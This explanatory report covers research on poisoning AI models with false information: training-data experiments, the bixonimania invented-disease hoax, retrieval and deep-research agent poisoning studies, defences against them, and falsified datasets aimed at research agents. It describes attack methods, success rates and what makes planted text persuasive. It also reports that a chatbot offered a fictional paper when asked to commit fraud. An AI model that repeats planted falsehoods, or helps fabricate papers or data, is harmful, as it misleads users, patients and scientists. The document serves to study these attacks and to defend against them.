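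An attacker would also have to persuade people to download the altered model. Han and colleagues suggest comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the file, with the original developer's. This would expose an edited copy, but not a false fact learned from the training data, because the developer's own file would contain it too.

### From capital cities to research findings

These experiments used a far larger share of false text than the 0.001% in the medical study. In the two smallest models, the 1,000 false statements per country made up about 35% of the training tokens and outnumbered the true statements by about two to one. Half of the documents Slocum's team used supported the false fact. All the experiments altered existing models, so none shows what happens when a few false papers are in the training data from the start.

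Most of the models were also small and open. Slocum and colleagues got strong results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, using synthetic conversations instead of documents. However, newer models could be better at checking what they have learned for errors.

Capital cities are an unusual target for false facts, because models have seen the correct answers many times. A new research finding is more like an event that happened after the training data ends, and false claims about such events were the easiest to plant. Because the model has not learned a true version, a false finding might affect its decisions more often than a false capital did, but nobody has tried one in a test like Guess the Capital.

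In their experiment closest to this topic, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on documents that placed the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then preferred the wrong location on all 12 of their direct probes, but correctly answered both questions about the spleen's position in a standard benchmark.

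## Bixonimania, an invented disease placed on the open web

Unlike the researchers who ran the training experiments, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, put her false text on the public web. In spring 2024, she and her team published blog posts and two fake papers about bixonimania, an eyelid condition they had made up, and asked commercial chatbots about it. Less than a month after the first post, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real. Later that year, a peer-reviewed journal published an article that cited one of the fake papers.

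### Two blog posts and two fake papers

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how a chatbot can end up stating a passing online mention as fact. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she invented a university, because universities rank highly as sources, and a researcher to go with it. She also used blogs because web crawlers copy them.

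The disease first appeared on 15 March 2024, when the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium under the account name gptmanuscript. One was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?"

Two preprints followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, describes a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink and affects about 1 person in 90,000. It reports a program that detects the disorder from photographs with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, reports a randomised trial in which 50 people supposedly spent up to 12 hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks. The reported increase in pigment around their eyes was 15%, compared with less than 2% in a control group.

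Both papers contain plain admissions that they are made up. The first includes the sentence "this entire paper is made up" in its results and mentions the disease's "fictional nature" in its conclusions. The second describes its participants as "made-up individuals". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and the listed funder is a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The disease's name is also a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions.

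Other signs require some knowledge of the subject. Both papers place blue light between 500 and 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The usual range is 380 to 500, according to the Barraquer Ophthalmology Centre's *How does blue light affect your eyes* (2023). The trial sorts its participants into Fitzpatrick skin types Q to Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale has six types, numbered I to VI.

Neither abstract mentions that the work is fictional, and the only clues in them are the wrong wavelengths and, in the second, the impossible skin types. Someone who read only the abstract, or a program that extracted claims from it as Scorpius's target did, would have missed every joke in the body of the paper. The reference lists add to the impression of an established field. Together they include six works with bixonimania in the title, some dated before the team invented the disease.

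The preprint server's checks did not stop either paper. The server received the paper by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024) on 15 April and approved it ten days later. It posted the second paper two days after submission.

### What the chatbots answered

Several news outlets have repeated the chatbots' answers, mostly taking them from an April 2026 report in *Nature*. Some answers give more information about their source than others.

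| Chatbot | Answer | Date | Could it have come from the question alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Bixonimania is "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" | 13 April 2024 | Yes, nothing in it is specific |
| Gemini | Excessive exposure to blue light causes it | 13 April 2024 | Only if the question mentioned blue light |
| Perplexity | It affects one person in 90,000 | Not given | Very unlikely |
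| ChatGPT | Whether a user's symptoms fitted the disease | April 2024 | Yes, if the question named the disease |

The Perplexity answer reported in La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026) is the clearest sign of copying, because a model is unlikely to guess the number in it. The same number is in the first preprint's abstract. It may also have been in the Medium post whose title is a question about how many people have the disease, so the number doesn't show which of the two Perplexity used.

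Copilot's sentence is much weaker evidence of poisoning. A model that had never encountered the word could hallucinate the same sentence about almost any unfamiliar medical name, just because the question implied that the disease exists.

Some of the team's questions named the disease. Others, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, described excess colour on the eyelids due to blue light. These descriptions are closer to what a worried person would type, although they already include the supposed cause.

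Osmanovic Thunström recalls one such conversation. She described pink eyelids, and the chatbot suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. When she ruled these out, it asked about screens. She said she spent a lot of time in front of one and was considering blue-light glasses. The chatbot then suggested several other conditions, including ordinary hyperpigmentation, and mentioned bixonimania only at the end.

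*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that some chatbots also gave advice, such as seeing an ophthalmologist. According to its headline, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but there is no visible basis for that claim. The recorded answers were responses to the team's own questions, and the experiment didn't measure how many members of the public received similar ones.

### Live search or training data?

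The dates suggest that the first answers came from live search, although Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training and traces the problem to Common Crawl.

Copilot and Gemini gave their answers 29 days after the first blog post. For the disease to reach them through training, a crawler would have had to copy the post, and the developers would have had to process the text, train a model on it and release that model, which normally takes many months. A search tool can find a new page within days, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Osmanovic Thunström also remembers noticing "immediately" that the chatbots had picked up the blogs.

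The preprints can't explain these two answers, because the server received the first preprint two days after Copilot and Gemini had answered. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) gives the paper's publication date as 15 March, four weeks before the answers, but that was the date of the blog posts.

The small amount of text also makes training an unlikely explanation. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant a simple trigger, and Slocum and colleagues typically used thousands to plant one false fact. Those experiments involved different models and measures of success, but both used far more text than two blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström had expected two posts to be too few for the word to show up at all.

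The symptom questions are the best evidence that models learned about bixonimania in training, because a model that produces the name without being given it appears to have learned it. However, a chatbot with a search tool writes its own queries. Once the conversation had turned to eyelids, pigment and blue light, the chatbot could have searched for those words and found the planted posts. Few other pages connected all three, so the posts might have ranked well.

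All of this is inferred from dates and quantities. Asking the same questions with the search tool switched off, or recording the pages each chatbot retrieved, would have tested it directly. Osmanovic Thunström describes neither in the interview, though she lists chatbots' use of "real-time information" from the internet as one of several weaknesses.

Training is a more plausible source for later answers. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025 to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. By then the preprints had been online for many months, long enough for developers to include them in the training text of new models. Those models could also search the web, so it remains uncertain whether the answers came from training or search.

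The difference affects how to repair the damage. If a chatbot found the disease by searching, removing the pages should stop the answers once the search index updates. If a model learned it in training, removing the pages would not change that model, and Tian and Rizoiu found that corrective training can leave traces of the false information.

### A citation in a peer-reviewed journal

The disease entered the medical literature on 27 November 2024, in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal owned by Springer Nature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described 250 patients at a hospital in northern India with dark circles around their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). In the discussion, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They added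 that research on the mechanism was under way, and cited the second fake preprint.

Everything in that passage could have come from the preprint's abstract, except that Banchhor and colleagues presented a call for more research as research already in progress. They also classified the disease as a form of a condition that they define as brown or dark brown patches, whereas the preprints mostly describe a pink tint on the eyelids.

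The citation suggests that nobody involved read the preprint closely. The methods section describes the trial participants as "made-up", and the title, printed in full in the journal's reference list, ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". The authors may have worked from the abstract, or an AI tool may have supplied the reference. Osmanovic Thunström links the case to the growing number of fake references in academic papers, which she takes as a sign that researchers rely on AI without reading the sources.

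The false citation played a small part in the argument. Patients with mild dark circles averaged about 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe ones 6.6 hours, although only 11 patients were in the severe group. This association can't establish that screens cause dark circles, since people with severe cases might differ in age, work or sleep. Banchhor and colleagues nevertheless wrote that prolonged screen time contributes to the condition, and the sentence about bixonimania immediately follows. A randomised trial of blue light would have provided the causal evidence that their own study lacked.

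*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. The authors disagreed with the decision, and they had some grounds, because the measurements of the 250 patients don't depend on the citation and a correction could have removed one sentence and one reference. But a reference this easy to recognise as fake gives readers reason to wonder how carefully the authors and reviewers checked the rest.

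For language models, the journal article was a more serious contamination than the blog posts. It was available through PubMed Central, one of the collections that Alber and colleagues counted as "stable", and a filter that trusted peer-reviewed sources would have let it through. Three other researchers introduced the claim into *Cureus*; the Gothenburg team never submitted anything to the journal.

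The same problem affects the use of specialised models in health care, a remedy that KevinMD repeats from *Nature*. A model trained only on medical literature would have avoided the Medium posts, but probably not the *Cureus* article. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real. This is plausible, since it gave search tools a second and more respectable source, but she reports no comparison of answers from before and after November 2024.

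The preprints stayed online longer than the article. The server withdrew them on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting them and three days after *Nature* reported the hoax. The notice on the paper by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content", which readers could already have recognised from the methods section in 2024.

### Newer models and a changed web

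OpenAI and Google responded to the reports by pointing to improvements in their newer models, and Reid (2026), in *AI was told about a fake disease*, notes that some chatbots had become suspicious of the disease. The newer models are probably harder to fool in this way. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, models that reason before answering were better than others at ignoring untrustworthy documents. A model that read the full preprints with any care would also find the admissions in them.

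In early 2026, some chatbots doubted that the disease existed, but others still suggested it to people who listed the symptoms. The companies' statement may be true of newer models on average and still not describe what a particular user received, because a chatbot's answer can vary with the model version, whether it searches, and chance.

*Nature* published its article on the hoax on 7 April 2026, and two days later the OECD published *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) in its database of AI incidents. Newspaper and magazine articles and an encyclopedia entry followed. As a result, a search for bixonimania now leads mostly to pages explaining that it is fake. Several AI systems began to give corrected answers after the *Nature* article.

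These corrections are useful to anyone who asks, but they are poor evidence that the chatbots' judgement has improved. The chatbots may be repeating the new pages, as they once repeated the old ones. A model whose training text ends before April 2026 could have learned the false version and still answer correctly when its search tool is on. No one seems to have published a systematic test of current models on bixonimania with search switched off.

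A fair test of whether newer models are less likely to treat an invented disease as real would need a new one that no news outlet has exposed. Researchers could put the documents about it in a private search index, to avoid adding more false medical information to the web, and give old and new models the same index.

### A search term with no true results

The word "bixonimania" had no meaning before the team invented it, so in April 2024 the planted posts could have supplied every search result that discussed the disease.

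Bixonimania is the extreme case of an obscure topic, and two blog posts could hardly have had the same effect on what models say about conjunctivitis. The experiment's symptom questions show the difference, since bixonimania came last when real conditions were also possible answers.

Evidence against an invented disease is also harder to find than evidence against a false claim about a real one. A false claim that aspirin cures migraine for life would conflict with many pages, but doctors have no reason to write that bixonimania does not exist until someone claims that it does. The model would have to infer the problem from the lack of any sources beyond two posts from one blogging account, when a real disease would normally appear in medical textbooks. A cautious answer would have mentioned this lack of sources. A person looking at ordinary search results might have noticed it without help,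 but the fluent summary left it out.

The same problem can arise outside the experiment because new names are common in medicine. A recently described syndrome or an experimental drug may also have only two or three sources, all from the same group. As with single-paper links in a knowledge graph, telling the reader how few independent sources exist would be less harmful than rejecting the term.

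The experiment leaves the size of the problem unknown because it had no control, such as a second invented name that the team asked about but never published. If chatbots had also called that second disease "intriguing and relatively rare", the blog posts would not have caused Copilot's answer. The team could also have asked the chatbots its symptom questions before 15 March, when no planted text existed, to see what they suggested.

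The published accounts also don't state how many questions the team asked, how often it repeated them, or what share of the answers accepted the disease. Readers can't work out that share from a few quotations. If a chatbot accepted the disease in one answer out of ten, someone who asked 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one such answer to quote. The quotations show that these chatbots could present the disease as real, but readers can't use them to rank the chatbots or measure improvement.

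It is also unclear what made the false text convincing. Osmanovic Thunström thought the university and the named researcher would matter, but Copilot and Gemini answered questions about the disease before the preprints existed. The papers' professional style may have helped later, since models tend to accept false medical claims more readily in a clinical format. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the lack of competing pages.

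### The ethics of publishing false science

Upworthy's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* says that the experiment may sound ethically dubious but that the team involved an ethics consultant. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that they also talked to physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. They chose a mild condition and filled the papers with jokes so that human readers would recognise the fakes.

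These precautions mainly protected people who opened the papers. A chatbot user saw only the answer, which described the disease but left out signs that it was invented, such as the mention of Starfleet Academy. Choosing a mild condition protected these users more, but it did not remove the risk. According to the first preprint, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most patients recover after two weeks with blue-light glasses. Someone with an eye infection who received that advice from a chatbot might have delayed treatment. There are no reports that this happened.

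The live experiment showed that the false claim could get past a preprint server's screening and then past a journal's authors, reviewers and editors, none of whom knew they were being tested. A private test could not have shown this. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London who was not involved, called the experiment "a master class" in how misinformation works, and was most worried that the scientific process had failed to filter out the papers. Osmanovic Thunström also argues that others could use the same method maliciously, which is a reason to expose the weakness before they do.

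The hardest part of the experiment to defend ethically is how long the fakes stayed up. The team had its first positive answers on 13 April 2024, before it had submitted either preprint. It could have stopped there, or withdrawn the papers that summer and published the results. The papers stayed online until 2026, three researchers lost a publication, and crawlers had about two years to copy the text into datasets that the team does not control. Leaving the papers online led to the *Cureus* citation, the most surprising result of the experiment, but the people it harmed had not agreed to take part.

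## False papers that a model is given or finds by searching

The first chatbot answers about bixonimania probably came from live search, and other researchers have tested this route under controlled conditions. Without changing the model's weights, they either gave it false text directly or added the text to what a search would return.

### Twenty fringe papers in two custom chatbots

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Thorne and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots around fringe physics. Both were custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by uploading documents and writing standing instructions. The team gave each one ten papers from viXra, a site that accepts papers without scientific screening, and told it to reason within them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 in November 2025 without web access.

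One set of papers was about gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that the LIGO detectors first recorded in 2015. The other was about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists have measured this number to better than one part in a billion but have no accepted way to calculate it from deeper principles.

The team asked six questions about gravitational waves and five about the constant, and compared the answers with those of experts and of standard ChatGPT. Standard ChatGPT broadly agreed with the experts, while the custom versions followed the viXra papers. On three of the gravitational-wave questions, for example, standard ChatGPT scored 6 to 10 out of 10, and the custom version scored 1 or 2.

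When the team asked whether a deeper law explains the constant, the fringe version answered yes and listed ten explanations, including sphere packing, knots in spacetime and the golden ratio. It concluded that the literature consistently derives the constant from deeper laws. But the ten explanations compete with one another, and one gives the constant's inverse as 136.85, while the measured value is 137.036.

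The errors about gravitational waves were subtler. The fringe version also answered yes when asked whether LIGO had detected any, but it described the signals as "field-intensity or vacuum waves" instead of curvature in spacetime. A test that scored only the yes or no would have counted this answer as correct. The non-physicists on the team admit they could not have spotted the difference without the experts.

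Whether this counts as manipulating a model depends on who writes the instruction and who reads the answer. A historian of fringe science who uploads ten papers and asks what they claim wants this behaviour, but someone else who uses the chatbot without knowing about the papers or the instruction is deceived. Collins and colleagues have that user in mind when they call such a model "maligned", and they argue that powerful interests could tailor answers this way in any field. They concede that nobody is likely to come across their two chatbots.

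The experiment therefore shows what an operator can do to users, but not that ten fringe papers can override a model's training by themselves. To test that, the team would have needed another chatbot with the same papers and no instruction to favour them. The two physicists on the team also chose the papers and wrote the questions. If they marked the answers too, they probably knew which system had written each one.

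In a companion paper, *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) draw on a 2014 study in which scientists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. They argue that such judgements depend on knowing which colleagues to trust, that scientists learn this mostly by talking face to face, and that language models have no access to those conversations. Their own results count against a strong version of this argument, since standard ChatGPT agreed with the experts. On settled questions, the written record evidently contains enough of the consensus for a model to reproduce it. The argument is more convincing for a new claim that specialists have dismissed in conversation but nobody has rebutted in print.

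### False advice in hospital notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a much larger test of supplied text, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. It covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to a summary on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website. The team's own announcement, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives figures of nine leading models and more than a million prompts, with no explanation for the difference.

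Each prompt contained a false medical claim from one of three sources. The first was a set of real hospital discharge notes, and the team had added one fabricated recommendation to each. One of these recommendations was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The second source was a collection of health myths from Reddit, and the third was 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors had written.

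Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with neutral wording, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of false claims overall, while some other models accepted more than 60%. Specialised medical models were not reliably better. One of them, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

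The team also added ten kinds of bad argument to the claims, and most of them lowered acceptance. When a prompt stated that many people supported a claim, acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average. Acceptance rose when a prompt stated that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim, or that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences.

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and posts is weak evidence for this, because the two sets contained different claims. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models' training text probably included rebuttals of many of them, whereas the advice in the notes was new. Each discharge note also surrounded its one false sentence with accurate details about a real patient, which the short posts lacked.

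A warning may help when the false text is in the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes an earlier study by the same group, in which a brief caution made chatbots repeat false medical details from a user's question less often. But in Pradhan and Goley's tests, a checklist of errors also made models discount valid statistics, so a fair test of any warning has to include true claims too.

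### Using a model only to transform text

Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in 2023 that scientists should stop treating language models as sources of knowledge. The University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers* describes their proposal, in which the user supplies vetted information and the model only converts it into another form. The model might rewrite bullet points as a conclusion, or write code that turns data into a graph. They call a model used this way a "zero-shot translator".

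The proposal deals with falsehoods in the training data and with hallucinations. It offers no protection if the supplied paper is itself false, because a faithful summary will repeat the paper's false claims. The summary's accuracy then depends on how well the paper was vetted. Reading the methods section would have been enough to expose the bixonimania preprints, but a carefully made fake might get past a specialist.

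The approach still lets the user know which document an answer came from, check the answer against it, and withdraw the answer if the paper turns out to be fraudulent. The user can do none of this when a model answers from its weights.

Models can also misrepresent the papers they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarise scientific texts and found that they may omit details that limit a study's conclusions. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* says the study covered almost 5,000 summaries and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. A summary of a fabricated trial could also omit an implausible sample or an odd choice of participants, details that might have made a reader suspicious.

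### Retrieved, then repeated

When a model searches for its own sources, a false document has to pass two stages. In a common design, software called a retriever converts the question Q and every document T into vectors, then scores each document by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the products:

$$S(Q,T)=\sum_{i} f_i(Q)\,g_i(T)$$

Here f and g are the programs that produce the vectors. The language model receives the k documents with the highest scores, where k is often 5. The score measures similarity of meaning, so a false passage about drug A and gout can score as high as a true one. For the poisoning to work, the model must then adopt the false passage's claim in its answer.

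Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. If a model never gives the planted answer without having retrieved the planted text, the attack's success rate is the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{false answer})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{repeated}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

In an experiment in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a search tool called Co-STORM retrieved a planted recommendation for an invented product or service in 60.6% of its runs. It named the product or service in 50.6% of the reports from those runs, which is 30.7% of all runs.

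Zou and colleagues took 100 general questions, such as who runs a particular company, from each of three question sets. They planted five false passages per question in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets.

In simpler attacks on the first question set, passages met only one condition. Text that matched the question but gave no false answer filled all the retrieved places, yet the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. Text that gave the false answer but was not tailored to the question filled about half of the places, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

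In the main results, the false passages faced very little competition from true text. The retriever returned five passages, and there were five false ones. These took 96% of the places on the first question set. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return more than five, genuine passages filled the extra places and the success rate fell. The defences they tried, including paraphrasing the question and filtering out text with unusual perplexity, were not enough to stop the attack.

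### One false passage

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, reduced the number of false passages to one per question. Each passage presented the false answer as a recent correction of the accepted one. They tested four small models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, on the same three question sets, which include questions such as which actor played a character in a 1995 film.

| Question set | Genuine passages searched | False passages added | Success, one passage per question | PoisonedRAG, also cut to one |
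|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91% | 30–46% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80% | 22–46% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 100 | 61–63% | 34–43% |

The highest success rates come from tiny collections. In the first row, nearly half of the collection was false, so false passages were easy to retrieve. The last row is closer to a real search, although the full MS-MARCO collection has 8.8 million documents. In that test, the retriever returned at least one false passage for 66% of the questions, and the models gave the planted answer to 61–63%. The models must therefore have given the planted answer at least 92% of the time when they received a false passage.

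A passage in this form could be hard to reject in science, because new results do overturn old ones and a model that ignored every correction would soon be out of date. But Lu and colleagues didn't test scientific questions or any defences, and they compared attacks using single runs that may have used different samples of questions.

### Thirteen words on a forum page

Deep-research tools break a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. The searches vary from run to run, so an attacker can't predict them. Zhang and colleagues found that this gives limited protection, because different searches on one topic often lead to the same pages. They asked three open tools 176 questions on 11 topics. Sites that publish content from users, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, accounted for 17–23% of the addresses the tools retrieved. One tool retrieved the same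 YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

To simulate an attack without changing any live page, the researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the snippet from one frequently retrieved page, recommending something that doesn't exist, such as an invented restaurant. Co-STORM's 30.7% comes from this test, and the other two tools, STORM and OmniThink, named the invented item in 37.1% and 21.7% of their reports. Zhang and colleagues conclude that getting the page retrieved is the bottleneck. This is true of Co-STORM's citations, because the tool cited the altered page every time it retrieved it. But the attack failed to get the item named about as often because Co-STORM left it out after retrieving the page as because it never retrieved the page.

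Thirteen extra words stand out in a snippet of about 25, so the researchers ran a second test in which the tools read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text made up only 0.5–3.9% of what the tools retrieved, but when the tools retrieved an altered thread, they still named the item in 30–53% of their reports. The models had little reason to doubt the planted text based on the genuine text around it, because a discussion of real restaurants doesn't contradict a recommendation for an invented one.

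Most of these questions concerned products and services. The 460 questions closest to science were about medical supplements and were based on real posts in online communities. The planted text recommended a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved the text for 21.5% of the questions and named the compound in 10% of its reports. Such attacks have apparently begun outside the laboratory too, since moderators of supplement forums acknowledged them after a draft of the study came out.

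All three tools used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. The researchers couldn't test commercial tools without posting false text on the live web, so they instead counted how often those tools cited sites with user posts. Such sites accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. A tool that rarely cited such pages may still have used them in its research.

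### Fabricated papers in research reports

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a scientist's use of these tools. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of research assignments in science, finance and other fields. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. They added these documents to what the research tools could retrieve, without publishing them online.

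Two open tools, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each wrote reports using three different language models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. Without false documents, no reports failed. With one false paper from an apparently prestigious institution, 54.7% failed. The rate was 61.0% with three false papers and 58.3% with five, so most of the effect came from the first paper.

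Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research by giving it the documents as the user's own files, with web search left on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The table compares formats and institutions, with three documents per task.

| False documents | Two open tools, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, prestigious institution | 61.0% | 54% |
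| Paper, middling institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, obscure institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, prestigious institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, prestigious institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, prestigious institution | 37.5% | 28% |

This experiment changed the format but kept the false conclusion the same, a comparison the hospital study lacked. These tools are more likely to accept a claim that looks like a paper, even though anyone can imitate the format. The institution's name also had an effect, especially on Gemini. In Slocum and colleagues' training experiments, by contrast, the names in the documents made no difference. One likely reason is that a retrieved document puts the name beside the claim while the model is writing.

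Timing had a larger effect than either. The false documents' conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before the tool wrote its report. Later searches can bring in other evidence that displaces an early falsehood, but no searches follow one that arrives at the end.

More capable models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro had the highest general score of the three models but also the highest failure rate in WebThinker, at 60%.

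### When the true text is there too

The tools in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could also find genuine web pages, but these often didn't prevent the error. However, some of the false conclusions concerned methods or results that don't exist, so few genuine pages would mention them, let alone refute them. The biomedical tests in *MIRAGE* showed that a falsehood is less likely to mislead a model when true answers appear beside it.

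A model may choose a false document even when it also has the correct one. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test of 21 models on 500 patient cases. For each case, the models had to choose between a genuine excerpt from a clinical guideline and a copy with one harmful change. They chose the altered copy 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Models chose whichever of the two excerpts came first in 72.7% of cases, so they were right 82.3% of the time when the genuine excerpt came first and 36.7% when it came second. Running each comparison in both orders and flagging any disagreement would expose much of this bias. By contrast, a false document's rank in the search results barely mattered in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the tools could combine everything they retrieved instead of having to pick one document.

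The models did worst on some of the most dangerous changes, including missing warnings, deleted allergy information and wrong doses, where they chose the altered copy 54–62% of the time. A missing warning is probably hard to catch because the altered text may contain no false sentence, so the model has to detect that something important is missing.

### Defences before, during and after the search

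Some defences try to stop models from retrieving false text. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites that host users' posts, which stopped any attacks through those sites. Co-STORM used 10.2 web addresses per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score is insensitive to the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking forums would also not stop a model from retrieving a fabricated paper from a preprint server.

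Perplexity filters did poorly again. The planted recommendations were more fluent than genuine forum posts, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would have discarded more of the genuine posts. Examining the finished report worked no better, because the attack had changed only a sentence or two. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other.

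Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. Without them, 60–76% of its reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. One defence was an instruction to treat retrieved claims as unverified until independent evidence supported them. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence on DeerFlow | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range over three models |
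|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the two defences worked best for two models, but for the third it worked worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection as the original tool, so it could find the false papers again and count them as confirmation. A checker with access to different sources might do better, as agents did when Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let them compare a poisoned graph with other material.

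The models could recognise these documents as misleading when judging them was the only task. Zhu and colleagues had asked five models with web search to judge each document, and kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. Three of these models also powered the research tools that later adopted the false conclusions. Ahdritz and Kleiman found a similar gap between how models rate sources and how they use them.

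Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend checking evidence whenever it enters the research, though they didn't test a tool that does so. Zhang and colleagues estimated that having a model screen every retrieved page would add 33–61% to the number of model calls their three tools make. Screening only pages with users' posts would add 7–11%, but it would miss fake papers, the format that proved most persuasive.

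## Falsified datasets and AI research agents

An agent that analyses falsified data can reach a false conclusion through its own calculations, whereas the fake papers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment stated their false conclusions outright. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026), Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested what happens when someone alters an open dataset and uploads the copy for an honest scientist's agent to find. They call this indirect data poisoning, because the attacker has no access to the agent, its user or its training data. Across 450 runs, agents reported the false findings without reservation about half the time and flagged a problem in 6% of runs.

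### The tobacco precedent

Gyevnár and colleagues compare the attack with the tobacco industry's campaign against research on smoking. They quote the sentence "Doubt is our product" from a 1969 document by the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and treat the document as a template for slipping favourable claims into research publications. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the document was instead a plan for advertisements that included text defending cigarettes, and the company later developed some for its Kool brand.

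The industry's research programme is a closer match. In 1954 the six major US manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. It offered well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence against smoking, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal documents to examine how the industry's lawyers helped select research projects.

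Gyevnár and colleagues describe a similar pattern in later scandals over pesticides and drugs. A company designed or funded a study, and its employees or hired writers drafted the paper. Academics then put their names on it, a respected journal published it, and the company hid its role throughout.

That took money and willing accomplices. A language model can now do much of the writing. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* describes a test in which researchers gave 13 models requests ranging from innocent questions to blatant fraud. xAI's Grok offered a "completely fictional" paper, while Anthropic's Claude usually pushed back.

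An attacker who falsified a dataset wouldn't need accomplices either. Honest scientists would analyze the data, believe the result and publish it under their own names. The attacker could then point to several apparently independent studies. Gyevnár and colleagues present this as a possible future attack and know of no real case.

### Five datasets, each falsified in two directions

The researchers took genuine data on five topics. For each topic, they made two altered copies with opposite results to see whether an attacker could choose the conclusion.

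| Topic | What the genuine data support | What the two false versions support | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants has changed little in recent years | It has widened, or narrowed, since 2021 | Kaggle |
| Fertility in the EU and UK | Immigration and fertility are not strongly correlated | A strong negative, or positive, correlation | GitHub |
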